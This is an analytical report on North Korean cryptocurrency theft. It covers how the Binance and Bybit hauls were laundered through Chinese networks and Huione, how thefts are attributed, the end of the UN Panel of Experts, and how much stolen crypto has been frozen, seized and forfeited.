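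The discount rate greatly affects how much North Korea gains. About $3.5 billion of the Binance money was not frozen. At a 5% discount, North Korea could turn it into $3.3 billion, but at 30% it would get only $2.4 billion.

The discount should depend on how risky the coins are. A trader has little reason to demand a large discount on coins that investigators have lost track of, since they are nearly as good as any others. Freshly stolen coins are riskier because they may be frozen. Issuers and others froze about 45% of what the hackers took from Binance. A launderer who expected that before buying the whole haul would have paid at most 55 cents on the dollar, and less to cover his own costs and profit. If Barnhart is right about how early TraderTraitor sells, it probably gives up a lot of money to avoid this risk.

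### When do the coins change hands?

Barnhart says TraderTraitor hands over its coins much faster than other North Korean groups, such as CryptoCore, so the Chinese buyers take the loss when coins are frozen after the sale. Freezes could still cost North Korea money later, because launderers who lose coins this way will offer less for the next batch.

The evidence from the Bybit theft only partly supports him. The Monitoring Team agrees that North Korea probably used Chinese intermediaries for some of the laundering, but it found North Koreans arranging sales themselves too. By April 2025, two months after the theft, they had worked with a Hong Kong broker to cash out more than $100 million of the Bybit money. A broker in Russia helped them cash out at least $60 million, some of it from Bybit. A North Korean in Cambodia moved coins so they could be sold in Hong Kong and elsewhere. TraderTraitor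 may sell part of a large haul immediately and leave the rest to other North Koreans.

The Team thinks all the stolen Bybit money had probably been cashed out by September 2025. The Binance money is at an earlier stage. Ari Redbord of TRM Labs said laundering it could take months or even years, in a late November Reuters report carried by AsiaOne (*North Korean launderers turn to little-known crypto services to move Binance haul*, 2026).

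### The Chinese networks

Some traders do more than exchange coins, and some evidently work for North Korea for years. According to the Monitoring Team, two employees of a technology company in Shenzhen also obtained false identity documents for North Korean hackers and helped them plan thefts between 2020 and 2022. Another trader sold coins on Paxful, a website where strangers trade cryptocurrency directly, and his addresses are linked to four North Korean thefts between 2021 and 2024.

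Individual traders can also handle large sums. In the U.S. Department of Justice's *Two Chinese Nationals Charged with Laundering Over $100 Million in Cryptocurrency*, prosecutors accused two men of laundering coins that North Koreans had stolen from a single exchange in 2018. The amount they allegedly laundered is more than 100 times the amount of stolen coins in Sim's case.

Most of these traders also serve other customers, which makes North Korea's money harder to pick out. Chinese-language guarantee services let launderers deal with customers they have never met. Chinese-speaking gangs already need such a network to launder money from online scams, so North Korea does not have to build one itself.

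### Huione Group

The best-documented part of this trade is Huione Group, a Cambodian conglomerate that included a payments company, a cryptocurrency business and an online marketplace for illegal goods and services. American officials believe it laundered around $4 billion, according to *FinCEN Designates Cambodia-Based Huione Group a 'Primary Money Laundering Concern'* (2025). FinCEN is the US Treasury's financial crime agency.

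FinCEN called Huione a "critical node" for laundering the proceeds of North Korean thefts, but North Korea seems to have been a minor customer of a business that relied mainly on other crime. The Monitoring Team cites at least $37.6 million that Huione laundered from the thefts at DMM Bitcoin, Atomic Wallet, CoinsPaid and Alphapo. That is less than 1% of the $4 billion Huione is accused of laundering in total, though more North Korean money may have gone unnoticed.

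Some of Huione's staff knew who they were dealing with. Between 2022 and 2024, officials at the group's payments company, Huione Pay, helped a North Korean with close ties to the spy agency change cryptocurrency into ordinary money, and at least one of them regularly met him in person. The Team describes transfers to one official worth only tens of thousands of dollars, so this is better evidence of a relationship than of large-scale laundering.

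Three governments complained to Cambodia in late 2024. Its central bank then declined to renew Huione Pay's licence, but the company kept operating. In October 2025 the United States issued a final rule, FinCEN's *Imposition of Special Measure Regarding Huione Group as a Foreign Financial Institution* (2025), which bars American banks from holding correspondent accounts for the group and requires them to check that other foreign banks are not using accounts held with them on the group's behalf.

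This cuts Huione off from dollars but does not close it, and a business like this can continue operating under another name. In June 2026 FinCEN's *Definition of Huione Group a Financial Institution Operating Outside the United States* (2026) proposed extending the rule to a company called H-Pay Service and to any "successor entity". The thieves can also switch to one of Huione's competitors.

### What the money buys

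Evidence that stolen cryptocurrency paid for particular North Korean purchases is limited, although governments often say that it pays for the country's weapons. The Monitoring Team lists five deals from 2024 and 2025 that involved USDT, but North Korea was the seller in three of them. It sought about $300 million for several tons of gold, agreed to sell portable anti-aircraft missiles to a buyer in Sudan for more than $10 million, and sold radios and ground radar to a customer in Laos. Because North Korea can also earn USDT through such sales, its purchases in USDT may not involve stolen coins.

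The table lists what North Korea bought or tried to buy. The helicopter entry is based on reporting by the South Korean newspaper Chosun Ilbo, as cited in Asharq Al-Awsat's *North Korean Money Launderer Transfers Funds to IRGC*.

| Goods | What reportedly happened | Evidence that cryptocurrency paid for them |
|---|---|---|
| Tobacco and communications equipment | Front companies bought them in 2018 | Fairly strong: American charges link the payments to stolen coins |
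| Armoured vehicle worth nearly $1 million | A buyer for North Korea meant to pay in USDT in 2025 | Weak: only an intention |
| Russian fuel | A North Korean company tried to pay in USDT in 2024 | Weak: only an attempt |
| Copper, used in ammunition | Officials used USDT in deals that included copper | Moderate: a government finding without details |
| Helicopter worth $300,000 | Sim's network bought it in Russia through a company in Zimbabwe | Weak: a press account, and the money may have come from labourers' wages |
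| Weapons components | Stolen money helps to pay for them | General statements by governments, with no purchase named |

North Korea also has other ways to pay for fuel. IStories' *Leaked Russian Records Reveal Obscure Firms Helping Bust North Korean Oil Sanctions* (2025) describes payments for Russian oil products through a Moscow trading firm, financial intermediaries in the UAE, and an exporter that says it specialises in beer. A company in Vladivostok received cash. One listed recipient of the fuel was an alleged front for North Korea's main arms exporter. Some of the money could have originally come from stolen coins, but the payments would look the same if it had come from coal or construction work.

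### Why investigators can rarely tie a coin to a missile

After a broker buys the coins, the blockchain shows them going to his next customer, who may have no connection with North Korea. Investigators can follow the purchase only with bank records, invoices or messages, as they did in Sim's case.

Even a complete record of how North Korea spent the stolen money would not show what the thefts paid for, because any dollar can replace any other. Suppose North Korea earns $1 billion abroad and spends $600 million on fuel and $400 million on weapons. It then steals $500 million and spends all of it on fuel. If it moves $500 million of its other income from fuel to weapons, the theft has more than doubled its weapons budget, although every stolen dollar bought fuel. If it leaves its other spending unchanged, the theft has added nothing to that budget. An investigator who saw only how it spent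 the stolen money could not tell which had happened.

A few cases link the stolen money more closely to weapons. In one, according to the Monitoring Team, a representative of Saeng Pil Trading Company, which deals in arms for the spy agency, controlled accounts in Cambodia that held part of the money from the Ronin theft. This connects a particular theft to an arms dealer, though not to anything he bought. The thefts probably help North Korea pay for its weapons, since the state controls the money and gives weapons a high priority, but nobody has published evidence that a particular theft paid for a particular missile.

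## The UN Panel of Experts and how thefts are attributed to North Korea

Until 2024, the closest thing to a neutral authority on North Korea's thefts was the UN Panel of Experts, which the Security Council created in 2009 under Resolution 1874 to investigate sanctions breaches. Its eight members included a Russian and a Chinese expert, which made it harder to dismiss as a Western project. Today most attributions, which publicly name the perpetrator of a theft, come from North Korea's adversaries and from companies that sell tracing services.

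The Panel could not search premises or force anyone to answer, so it wrote to governments, companies and individuals to ask for information. In the UN Security Council 1718 Committee's *Chair’s statement* (2024), the head of the sanctions committee urged governments to share what they knew, confidentially if necessary, and complained that many had never filed their required reports on how they enforced the sanctions. The Panel therefore depended on voluntary help, which for cyber theft came mostly from a few governments with good intelligence services and a few security companies.

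In its last full report, dated 7 March 2024, the Panel said it was investigating 58 suspected North Korean attacks on cryptocurrency companies between 2017 and 2023, worth about $3 billion. That figure covers suspected thefts still under investigation, though people often quote it as the amount North Korea stole.

### Russia's veto

On 28 March 2024 Russia vetoed an American proposal in the Security Council to extend the Panel's mandate until 30 April 2025. Thirteen of the 15 members voted for it and China abstained, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Extend Mandate for Expert Panel Assisting Sanctions Committee*. The mandate expired a month later.

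Much of the argument was about whether the sanctions should expire. They have no end date, so they last until the Council votes to lift them, and the United States can veto that vote. The Panel's mandate expired every year, so any permanent member could end it by vetoing its renewal. According to the Arms Control Association's *Russia Ends North Korean Sanctions Panel*, Russia, with China's support, wanted the sanctions to need yearly renewal too. Russia could then have ended them with a single veto, which explains why the United States called the conditions "completely unacceptable".

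Russia and China have long argued that the Council should ease the sanctions to encourage talks. Their argument has some merit, because North Korea has less reason to make concessions if one country can keep the sanctions in place forever. Russia's ambassador, Vasily Nebenzia, also accused the Panel of repeating biased Western information.

The Panel's supporters thought Russia had a simpler motive, which was to end scrutiny of its arms trade with North Korea. North Korea was sending Russia ballistic missiles and other weapons for its war in Ukraine, in breach of the sanctions that the Panel monitored. In the *Joint Statement Following Russia’s Veto of the Mandate Renewal* (2024), published by the Permanent Mission of Japan to the UN, five governments called the veto an attempt to "silence independent, objective investigations". The timing favours this explanation, because Russia had voted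 to renew the Panel a year earlier, when the sanctions were just as permanent. But Nebenzia's complaint about sources was partly fair. For example, the Panel relied on one member state for its finding on what was probably the KuCoin theft.

AsiaOne's *North Korea's sanctioned coal trade rebounds as UN monitoring lapses* (2026) reports that, according to a human rights group in Seoul, North Korea's banned coal and mineral exports have recovered without UN oversight. The Panel's end may have contributed, but the trade runs through China and Russia, and the Panel could not have forced either country to stop it.

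### Eleven governments take over

In October 2024 eleven governments set up the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team (MSMT) to continue the Panel's work. They are Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. The Team's first report, in May 2025, covered military cooperation between North Korea and Russia, according to a joint statement published by the UK government. The second, in October 2025, covered cyber theft and IT workers. The third, *The DPRK’s Use of Overseas Labour to Violate and Evade UN Sanctions* (2026), covered North Koreans working abroad.

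In its cyber report, the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team counted only thefts that its members could attribute to North Korea "with a high degree of certainty". These thefts totaled at least $2.8 billion between January 2024 and September 2025. The Panel's $3 billion included suspected cases, so the two totals are not comparable.

The Team has no UN mandate, and its reports are not Security Council documents. Unlike the Panel, it has no formal role in proposing names for the UN blacklist. It presented its cyber findings at a side event, according to UN Web TV's *Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team (MSMT) 2nd Report Rollout Event*. None of its members would be inclined to defend North Korea, Russia or China. The Team partly makes up for this by consulting the countries it names. Before the 2026 report, it notified 35 of them, and it published their replies when they contained new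 and substantive information.

Because the Team works outside the UN, Russia and China cannot delay or soften its reports. Its members can also impose their own sanctions. In October 2026, the eleven governments and the European Union welcomed new American, Australian and EU sanctions over North Korea's cyber activities and overseas workers, according to Yonhap's *N. Korea slams multination statement backing anti-Pyongyang sanctions as 'strategic failure'* (2026).

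North Korea's UN mission called the Team an illegal body with no link to the UN and its cyber findings a fabrication, according to Particle News' *U.S. Briefs U.N. on DPRK Sanctions Evasion*. Hou (2026), in *North Korea denounces MSMT as ‘ghost group’ over its overseas labor findings*, reported a similar denunciation in September 2026. North Korea is right that the Team is not a UN body, but that doesn't affect whether the findings are true.

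Outsiders cannot check many of the attributions. For example, the cyber report attributes the thefts from BingX and Phemex, two exchanges in Singapore, to North Korea based only on information from an unnamed member government.

### Malware, servers and forged clues

Writing malware takes time, so hackers reuse it. Investigators compare malware found on a victim's computer with malware from earlier attacks, looking for unusual code, passwords or encryption keys that unrelated hackers would be unlikely to share. They also check which servers the malware contacts. The FBI built much of its Bangladesh Bank case on such overlaps.

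A link like this can identify a person without identifying his employer. In early 2024 Microsoft found that a hacking group it calls Moonstone Sleet was promoting an online tank game that contained malware. One of the Team's governments separately reported that Sin Chong Min, a manager of North Korean IT workers, was responsible for a game at the same web address. The shared address connects the group to Sin, who had past ties to Chinyong, the defence ministry's software company, but the Team found no further sign that Chinyong was involved and lists the group's affiliation as unconfirmed.

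Hackers can also plant clues that point to someone else, which investigators call a false flag. In February 2018 malware disrupted the opening of the Winter Olympics in South Korea. Part of it matched earlier Lazarus malware, and some analysts suspected North Korea. The matching part was a hidden record of the tools supposedly used to build the program. Researchers at the security company Kaspersky then found that this record did not fit the rest of the code and that someone had copied it in. The United States later charged Russian military intelligence officers with the attack. A thief has a reason to do the same, because police who blame Pyongyang may stop looking for anyone else. But keeping up the deception through months of emails, server rentals and laundering would be much harder than forging one part of a file.

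Criminals also share tools, so the malware found at Coincheck was weak evidence of North Korean involvement. A match with code found only in North Korean attacks is much stronger evidence.

### When coins from two thefts meet

Investigators can also use the ledger to link thefts. If coins from two thefts arrive at the same address, the same people may have carried out both.

When coins from a known North Korean theft and a second theft reach the same address, North Korea very probably committed the second theft too if the hackers control that address. But if the address belongs to a launderer with ten customers, any of them could have committed the second theft. Coins that come together within hours of a theft are therefore better evidence than coins that come together a month later, after several sales. If Barnhart is right that TraderTraitor sells its coins almost immediately, a launderer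 could have brought the coins together even that early.

Any doubt about who committed the first theft also applies to the second when the two are linked. If investigators were only 80% sure that North Korea committed the first, even a perfect link between the thefts could not, by itself, make them more than 80% sure about the second.

Laundering habits are even weaker evidence, because another thief who hired the same Chinese networks could leave a trail much like the 45-day cycle that Chainalysis describes. The reasoning can also be circular. If analysts use a laundering pattern to decide which thefts are North Korean, and then study those thefts to describe the North Korean pattern, the pattern will look more consistent than it is.

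Investigators usually combine several kinds of evidence. Suppose that 10% of thefts by other thieves involve malware that matches North Korea's, and 10% involve an address shared with North Korean coins. If the two are unrelated, both will occur in only 1% of these thefts. But if the thieves got both the malware and the launderer from the same criminal market, the share could be close to 10%.

The same caution applies when several organisations agree. The Team drew up its list of thefts together with Chainalysis and the security company Mandiant, so their agreement that North Korea was responsible should not count as three separate findings.

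### Seized devices and secret intelligence

Seized computers are some of the best evidence available because they can contain chats, passwords and payment records that a thief never expected anyone to read. Prosecutors may also have to defend this evidence in court. But the hackers are mostly in North Korea, China or Russia, so American agents usually seize helpers' computers instead. A helper may not know who hired him, and the names on his computer may belong to people whose identities the North Korean workers stole.

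Secret intelligence might reveal who planned a theft while it is still going on, if a government has broken into a North Korean network, intercepted a call or recruited an informant. The government can rarely publish what it learns without losing the source. An informant can also lie, and an analyst can misread an intercepted message. Outsiders can't find these errors when the evidence is secret, and other agencies may repeat the conclusion without having seen the evidence.

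### Bybit and Binance

The FBI attributed both of the largest thefts to TraderTraitor within days. The table compares what was public at the time.

| | Bybit | Binance |
|---|---|---|
| Date of the theft | 21 February 2025 | 29 October 2026 |
| First prominent accusation | ZachXBT, an anonymous investigator, the same day | TRM Labs, before the FBI |
| FBI attribution | 26 February, after five days | 31 October, after two days |
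| What the FBI published | The group's name and a list of addresses | The group's name and a list of addresses |
| State of the investigation | Outside companies had traced the attack to Safe | Binance suspected one engineer's laptop |

Some of the evidence for attributing the Bybit theft to North Korea was public. The day after the theft, ZachXBT showed that an address had received coins from both Bybit and the Phemex theft a month earlier. Mandiant later added evidence from the Safe developer's laptop. The ledger and the laptop are separate sources, so they support each other better than two ledger traces would.

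The Binance attribution was faster and came with less explanation. Yonhap's *FBI says N. Korea responsible for over $6 bil. crypto theft* (2026) quotes the FBI's statement, which names North Korea and describes how the hackers were converting the coins, but does not explain how the FBI identified them. The FBI made the accusation before Binance had worked out how the thieves got in. According to Muncaster's *FBI Attributes Binance Heist to North Korea’s TraderTraitor* (2026), the hackers' self-destructing tools had also made the forensic work harder. The FBI may have relied on the ledger, on files that Binance shared, or on intelligence it already had about the group, but it has not said which.

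Radcliffe's *FBI Says North Korea Behind $6 Billion Binance Crypto Theft* describes how TRM Labs reconstructed the theft from the ledger. About 36 hours before the theft began, the main operator received three small withdrawals from the mixer Tornado Cash. The hackers later tested their code on a wallet, four hours before the theft started. Anyone can look up these transactions, but money from a mixer is weak evidence of identity.

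North Korea denied the Binance theft on 3 November. *North Korea denies involvement in Binance hack and criticizes FBI probe* (Kim and Kim, 2026) quotes Kim Yo Jong, the sister of the country's leader, calling the accusation "a trite provocation" and saying the United States was "blindly linking" North Korea with cybercrime. It also reports that the country has mostly denied involvement in earlier attacks, including the 2014 attack on Sony Pictures and the WannaCry malware of 2017. The quoted remarks are about American motives and don't address the evidence. North Korea would probably issue the same denial whether or not it was guilty, so the denial is weak evidence either way.

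The attribution to TraderTraitor is probably right in both cases. For Binance, the fake job interview and the months of preparation resemble the group's earlier thefts, and few other groups have shown they can do this. But another skilled group could have used the same approach, and the public evidence is thinner than it was for Bybit.

### How Coincheck entered a UN report

The 2018 Coincheck theft shows how an attribution to North Korea can spread on weak evidence. In October 2018 the security company Group-IB included Coincheck among five exchange thefts, worth $571 million in total, that it attributed to Lazarus Group. The Panel of Experts repeated that figure in its March 2019 report, and news organisations then quoted it as a UN finding.

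Group-IB valued the Coincheck theft at $534 million, about 94% of its $571 million total for five thefts. The other four came to $37 million. The total appeared in a company's report, a UN report and a newspaper, but it came from one source and depended mostly on one disputed case. A reader who saw all three might have thought that three sources agreed.

The ledger did not establish who stole the NEM. The thief sold much of it at a discount through a website on the dark web, and Japanese police later arrested or referred to prosecutors about 30 people suspected of buying it. Once that many strangers hold the coins, later transfers are very weak evidence of who stole them.

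### What a sceptic can check

A sceptic can check the FBI's address lists without trusting the FBI. Greig reports that the list in the Binance case gives addresses where TraderTraitor stored the stolen coins. Starting from Binance's known wallets, anyone can follow the coins to those addresses and see when they moved and what the holders exchanged them for. This tracing can confirm the theft, show its approximate size and reveal links to other thefts, but it can't establish the nationality of the person holding the keys.

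Security companies often publish malware samples and lists of servers, which independent researchers can compare with older attacks. Court papers are also useful because indictments and affidavits give details, such as dates, accounts and messages, that others could disprove. The Coincheck case shows why it also helps sceptics to check where each figure first appeared.

Checking the Team's cited sources can turn up mistakes. Its cyber report states that Bybit's customers withdrew $4 million shortly after the theft, but the footnote cites a CoinDesk article whose headline puts the withdrawals at more than $4 billion. Readers can catch that error by following the footnote, whereas only people with access to the unpublished information from a member government could find any similar error there.

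## How much stolen cryptocurrency has been frozen, seized and returned

By early December 2026, Binance had publicly recovered about $28 million, less than 0.5% of the $6.34 billion that hackers stole from it in October. The Korea Daily's *Binance hack recovery* (2026) called this the first major recovery and credited the stablecoin issuer BitGo with helping. Token issuers and others had frozen far more, around $2.7 billion, soon after the theft. A freeze only stops the thief from moving the coins. In a seizure, the authorities take control of the coins under a court order, and forfeiture then transfers ownership to the state, which can return them to the victim.

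The same coins can go through all of these stages, so the columns below overlap and cannot be added together.

| Case | Stolen | Frozen | Seized or forfeited | Returned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ronin, 2022 | $540–620 million | Unknown | About $30 million seized by September 2022, and about $6 million in Norway in 2023 | No total published |
| Harmony, 2022 | $100 million | $1.4 million and 124 bitcoin | Unknown | Unknown |
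| Four thefts in 2023 | $382 million | $15.1 million | $15.1 million seized; forfeiture requested in 2025 | None announced by November 2025 |
| Sim's network | Not mainly theft; over $24 million laundered | $7.74 million | $7.74 million seized; forfeiture requested in 2025 | Unknown |
| Bybit, 2025 | $1.46 billion | About 4% | Unknown | The token's own team took back cmETH worth $43 million |
| Binance, 2026 | $6.34 billion | $2.7–2.85 billion | Court authority over more than $1.2 billion | About $28 million |

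Chainalysis announced the $30 million Ronin seizure, and Norwegian police announced theirs the following February. In the Harmony case, the exchanges Binance and Huobi froze $1.4 million after earlier intercepting 124 bitcoin, worth roughly $2.5 million, according to Bitcompare's *Binance and Huobi freeze $1.4M worth of stolen crypto assets*. In March 2025, the FBI seized a little over 15 million USDT from the hackers behind the four 2023 thefts from companies based in Estonia, Panama and Seychelles, according to the Justice Department. The known freezes and seizures cover only about 4 to 7% of what the hackers took in all these thefts.

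The authorities did better against Sim, the banker accused of converting coins for North Korea. The $7.74 million equals about a third of what he allegedly laundered, though the two sums may not cover exactly the same money. The authorities probably did better partly because employers often paid the IT workers in stablecoins.

### Who can freeze a coin

A stablecoin is a smart contract that records how many tokens each address holds. Tether, which issues USDT, and Circle, which issues USDC, can blacklist any address, and the contract then blocks transfers from it. A thief who controls the address still has the private key but can't use it to move the tokens. Some issuers can also cancel frozen tokens and create the same number for the rightful owner.

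An exchange can freeze any coin, including bitcoin, by locking the customer's account, but only after someone has deposited the coin there. Redbord of TRM Labs thought that recovering more of the Binance money depended on finding it at exchanges in time, according to EconoTimes' *Tether and Circle Froze About $2.4 Billion in Binance Theft Funds* (2026).

Bitcoin and ether have no issuer that could freeze stolen coins. The operators of the computers that process transactions could stop a thief only by agreeing to ignore his transactions, and there are too many independent operators for that to be realistic. Operators of smaller networks sometimes do agree. After a theft from the exchange Cetus in May 2025, the validators of the Sui ledger refused to process the thief's transactions.

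Arbitrum, a network built on top of Ethereum, has a Security Council with emergency powers. After the Binance theft, the council moved stolen coins without the hackers' key, according to Basis Desk's *Tether, Circle, Arbitrum Freeze 44% of Stolen Binance Funds* (2026). The drawback, according to Brooks's *Arbitrum’s $30M Recovery Exposes Centralization Risks* (2026), is that Arbitrum is less decentralised than its users may have assumed. The council could use the same power to take coins from anyone else.

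### The race to swap

Thieves who hold stablecoins try to exchange them for ether or bitcoin before the issuer freezes them. Once a thief has sold his USDT, the tokens belong to other traders, and Tether, which issues USDT, can't freeze them without hurting people who did nothing wrong.

In the fastest case of 2025, thieves moved the stolen funds after two seconds, according to the analysis company Global Ledger. In another case, all the money reached a mixer or an exchange-like service in just under three minutes. Larger sums take longer, partly because a big sale lowers the price the seller gets.

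Suppose a pool on a decentralised exchange holds 10,000 ether and 20 million USDT, so that one ether costs $2,000. Many such pools keep the product of the two amounts constant. If a thief adds 20 million USDT, the amount of USDT in the pool doubles, so the amount of ether must halve. He receives 5,000 ether at $4,000 each, twice the market price. He could get a better price by selling a little at a time in many pools, but that would give USDT's issuer longer to freeze the rest.

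The Binance hackers could swap only part of their stablecoins before the issuers froze them. Tether froze 971 million USDT 37 minutes after the main theft, and Circle froze 823 million USDC three minutes later, according to TRM Labs figures in Novaknown's *Binance's $6.36bn Hack* (2026). Tether's total soon passed 1.5 billion USDT, according to Chowdhary's *How Circle and Tether Froze Billions From the Binance Hack* (2026).

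Issuers don't always act this quickly. Six months earlier, the hackers who robbed the DeFi service Drift moved their USDC between blockchains through Circle's own transfer service. The newsletter Killchain puts the amount moved at $285 million, but TRM Labs gives the same figure for the whole theft, so the part in USDC may have been smaller. Circle had the technical power to freeze the tokens in both cases and used it much more effectively in October.

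### What happened to the frozen Binance money

Binance first estimated that roughly $3 billion had been frozen, according to the Associated Press' *Blockchain intelligence firms link North Korea to $6.3B hack on Binance* (2026). Elliptic later counted $2.85 billion and the US government more than $2.7 billion. The counts may use different dates and prices. A Justice Department official said the department had helped halt "about half" of the theft, which is slightly high, since the two later counts give 43% and 44%.

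On 12 November the department announced that a court had authorised it to seize or restrain more than $1.2 billion. Restraining a coin means locking it where it is, as Stone (2026) explains in *Binance Hack Money*. The sum is part of the $2.7 billion, according to *Feds announce seizure of $1.2 billion from Binance theft* (Greig, 2026). The department had announced no such authority over the other $1.5 billion or so. Issuers are probably keeping much of that money frozen by choice, although courts elsewhere may also have issued orders.

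By 27 November, Binance had replaced its customers' coins, mostly with its own money. The word "recovery" has caused some confusion, since a headline that day, *Binance lifts crypto withdrawal freeze as '$6.3bn theft recovery complete'* (Cabral, 2026), could suggest that the hackers' coins had come back. Five days earlier, Binance would not confirm how much stolen money it had received, according to Radar Digital. The $28 million may therefore be an undercount, but there is no public evidence of a much larger sum.

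Arbitrum's Security Council froze another $30 million or so, made up of 8,426 ether and 74.6 million ARB, the network's own token. The council could freeze the coins in an emergency but needs a vote of Arbitrum's token holders to release them. Binance asked for that vote on 5 November. By 2 December the proposal had 160.6 million votes in favour, above the required 150 million, according to CoinLab's *Arbitrum DAO vote to give Binance 8,426 ETH, 74.6M ARB hits quorum* (2026). Voting was due to close on 4 December, and the coins can't be released for at least 18 days after that, so Binance can't get them before 22 December.

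If the vote passes, the network will temporarily change one of its contracts so that it can move the ether out of the frozen address. Binance must also protect the council's members and Arbitrum's developers from legal claims over the transfer. The ether's value fell from about $19 million on 5 November to about $13 million on 3 December.

A freezing order from Abu Dhabi could complicate the transfer. The courts of Abu Dhabi Global Market, a financial district with its own legal system, issued the order on 18 November, with a hearing on its status set for 1 December. Companies and people within the court's reach could face penalties for moving the coins, though the order can't stop a hacker who holds the private key. Arbitrum's proposal allows the transfer only if it complies with any such legal restraint.

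Within days, the issuers could no longer freeze much of the remaining money. By 7 November the hackers had converted stolen assets worth about $175 million into roughly 2,300 bitcoin, according to EconoTimes' *Elliptic Traces $175 Million in Binance Theft Into Bitcoin (BTC)* (2026). Two weeks later, wallets linked to the attack still held about $2.35 billion. Investigators could see this money but could not freeze most of it unless the hackers sent it to a cooperative exchange.

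### Why Bybit's bounty found so little to freeze

Bybit offered a bounty of 10% of any money recovered, half for whoever froze it and half for whoever helped trace it. The bounty could have paid up to about $140 million. On 21 April 2025, two months after the theft, Bybit's chief executive, Ben Zhou, reported that people had sent 5,443 tips, of which 70 were valid. Exchanges and others had frozen 3.84% of the stolen money, or about $56 million at its value when stolen. Another 68.57% was still traceable, and 27.59% had "gone dark".

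The bounty mainly rewarded people for finding coins, but investigators could already find most of them in the first weeks. They had no one who could freeze ether and bitcoin. The offer of a share of the bounty evidently did not persuade THORChain's operators or the exchange eXch to refuse the stolen money.

The cmETH tokens fit this explanation, because their own team had the power to take them back.

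### Better defence or different coins?

Third parties froze about 44% of the money stolen from Binance and 4% of the money stolen from Bybit. This may be because more than half of the Binance money was in stablecoins, which issuers can often freeze, while almost none of the Bybit money was. The difference therefore doesn't necessarily show that defenders improved in the 20 months between the thefts.

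A rough calculation can distinguish between the two explanations. By Elliptic's count, the Binance hackers stole about $3.46 billion in stablecoins and $2.97 billion in other coins. Tether and Circle froze at least $2.3 billion of the stablecoins. No one could have frozen more than about $2.7 billion of them, because the hackers had already swapped $786 million. Other coins must therefore make up between about $180 million and $530 million of the $2.85 billion frozen in total.

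Defenders therefore froze 67 to 77% of the stablecoins but only 6 to 18% of everything else. At those rates, they would have frozen 6 to 18% of a theft with Bybit's mix of coins, compared with the 4% that Zhou reported. The different mix therefore accounts for at least two-thirds of the gap in the share frozen, and perhaps nearly all of it. The estimate combines figures from several companies, so it could be off by a few percentage points, but an error of that size would not change the conclusion.

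Speed still mattered a great deal, because the hackers could have swapped much more if Tether and Circle had waited until the next day. The large share of stablecoins would then have helped Binance very little. The issuers responded better than in the Drift case, but their response would not have saved a victim that held only bitcoin and ether, and thieves who had a choice of wallets could learn to take those coins first.

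### Why forfeiture takes years

American prosecutors usually turn seized coins into government property through civil forfeiture. The government sues the coins rather than a person, so it does not need to arrest or convict anyone. It has to show that the coins probably came from a crime or were involved in one. People who think the coins are theirs can claim them, and a judge decides which claims are legitimate, as the Associated Press's *FBI says US has seized $1.2 billion worth of cryptocurrency* (2026) describes.

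A forfeiture case can take two years to reach court. Hackers carried out the four thefts of 2023 in July and November. The FBI seized the USDT in March 2025, and prosecutors filed two forfeiture complaints, one that October and one in November. In Sim's case, the Department of Justice restrained the money in connection with his April 2023 indictment but did not ask for forfeiture until 2025. Investigators have to link particular coins to a particular crime, sometimes through mixers and several blockchains, and gather evidence they can present in open court.

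Competing claims can add delay. Binance will probably be the main claimant to its stolen coins, because it has already reimbursed its customers. It announced on 12 November that it had replaced everything, according to Law360's *FBI Seizes $1.2B In Crypto Tied To Binance Heist*. But some of the coins may now belong to people who bought them honestly. Users of the lending service Aave, for example, would lose out if a court gave Binance the USDT that secures the hackers' unpaid loan.

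People who have won American court judgments against North Korea might also claim a share, arguing that the coins had become North Korean property. That argument looks weak for coins taken directly from Binance, because a thief does not normally own what he steals. It would be stronger for IT workers' wages, because employers paid them willingly, though under false pretences.

Victims can also go to court without waiting for prosecutors, but they have to prepare a careful case quickly. A judge can freeze a wallet before its holder hears about the case, provided the claimant discloses everything relevant, including facts that hurt the claim. A Hong Kong court lifted one such order over a Binance wallet in October 2025 because the claimant had not disclosed enough and had not shown that the matter was urgent or needed secrecy, according to Davis Polk's *Hong Kong Court discharges proprietary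 injunction against cryptocurrency exchange Binance* (2025).

### What an indictment does without an arrest

North Korea will not hand over people who steal on its orders, so Park Jin Hyok and the two men charged after him have never faced trial. The thefts have grown enormously since the first charges in 2018. Nobody can know whether the charges prevented any thefts, but the charges have not stopped the hackers.

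Indictments are more useful for reaching the money than for catching the people charged. Sim's indictment gave prosecutors a case in which they could restrain the $7.74 million, even though he remained free. Prosecutors can also use charges to publish names and addresses for exchanges to check against their records, and governments can use the charges as a basis for sanctions and rewards.

They also make travel riskier, which matters most for helpers who live outside North Korea, China and Russia. Polish police arrested Oleksandr Didenko, the Ukrainian who sold identities to IT workers, in May 2024, and he was in American custody by the end of that year. He agreed to forfeit more than $1.4 million, but the authorities had seized only about $570,000 from him and his partners and still had to collect the rest.

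## How much North Korea earns and what share of its finances it is

According to TRM Labs, North Korean hackers stole about $7.4 billion in cryptocurrency in the first ten months of 2026, more than in the previous nine years combined. That figure is gross proceeds, the market value of the coins when they were stolen. North Korea can spend only the net proceeds, which are what remains after freezes, brokers' fees and price losses. The Binance theft makes up most of the 2026 total and will probably net North Korea between $1.7 billion and $3.3 billion.

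### The yearly totals

The most widely quoted yearly figures come from Chainalysis. Its analysts decide which thefts North Korea committed, value the coins at the time of each theft and add up the results.

| Year | Chainalysis | Other counts |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | About $0.3 billion (implied) | – |
| 2021 | At most $1.3 billion (implied) | – |
| 2022 | $1.1 billion | – |
| 2023 | $0.66 billion | Monitoring Team: about $0.8 billion (implied) |
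| 2024 | $1.34 billion | Monitoring Team: $1.19 billion |
| 2025 | $2.02 billion | Monitoring Team: $1.65 billion by September |
| 2026, to late October | $6.8–8.1 billion (implied) | TRM Labs: $7.4 billion |

The 2022 figure appears in ThaiCERT's *North Korean hackers stole over $1.34 billion worth of cryptocurrency in 2024*, and the 2023 figure in *2024* (2025), a repost of a Daily NK article. The implied figures are calculations from other published numbers. For example, BeInCrypto reported that the 2025 total was about 570% above the 2020 total, which puts 2020 at roughly $0.3 billion.

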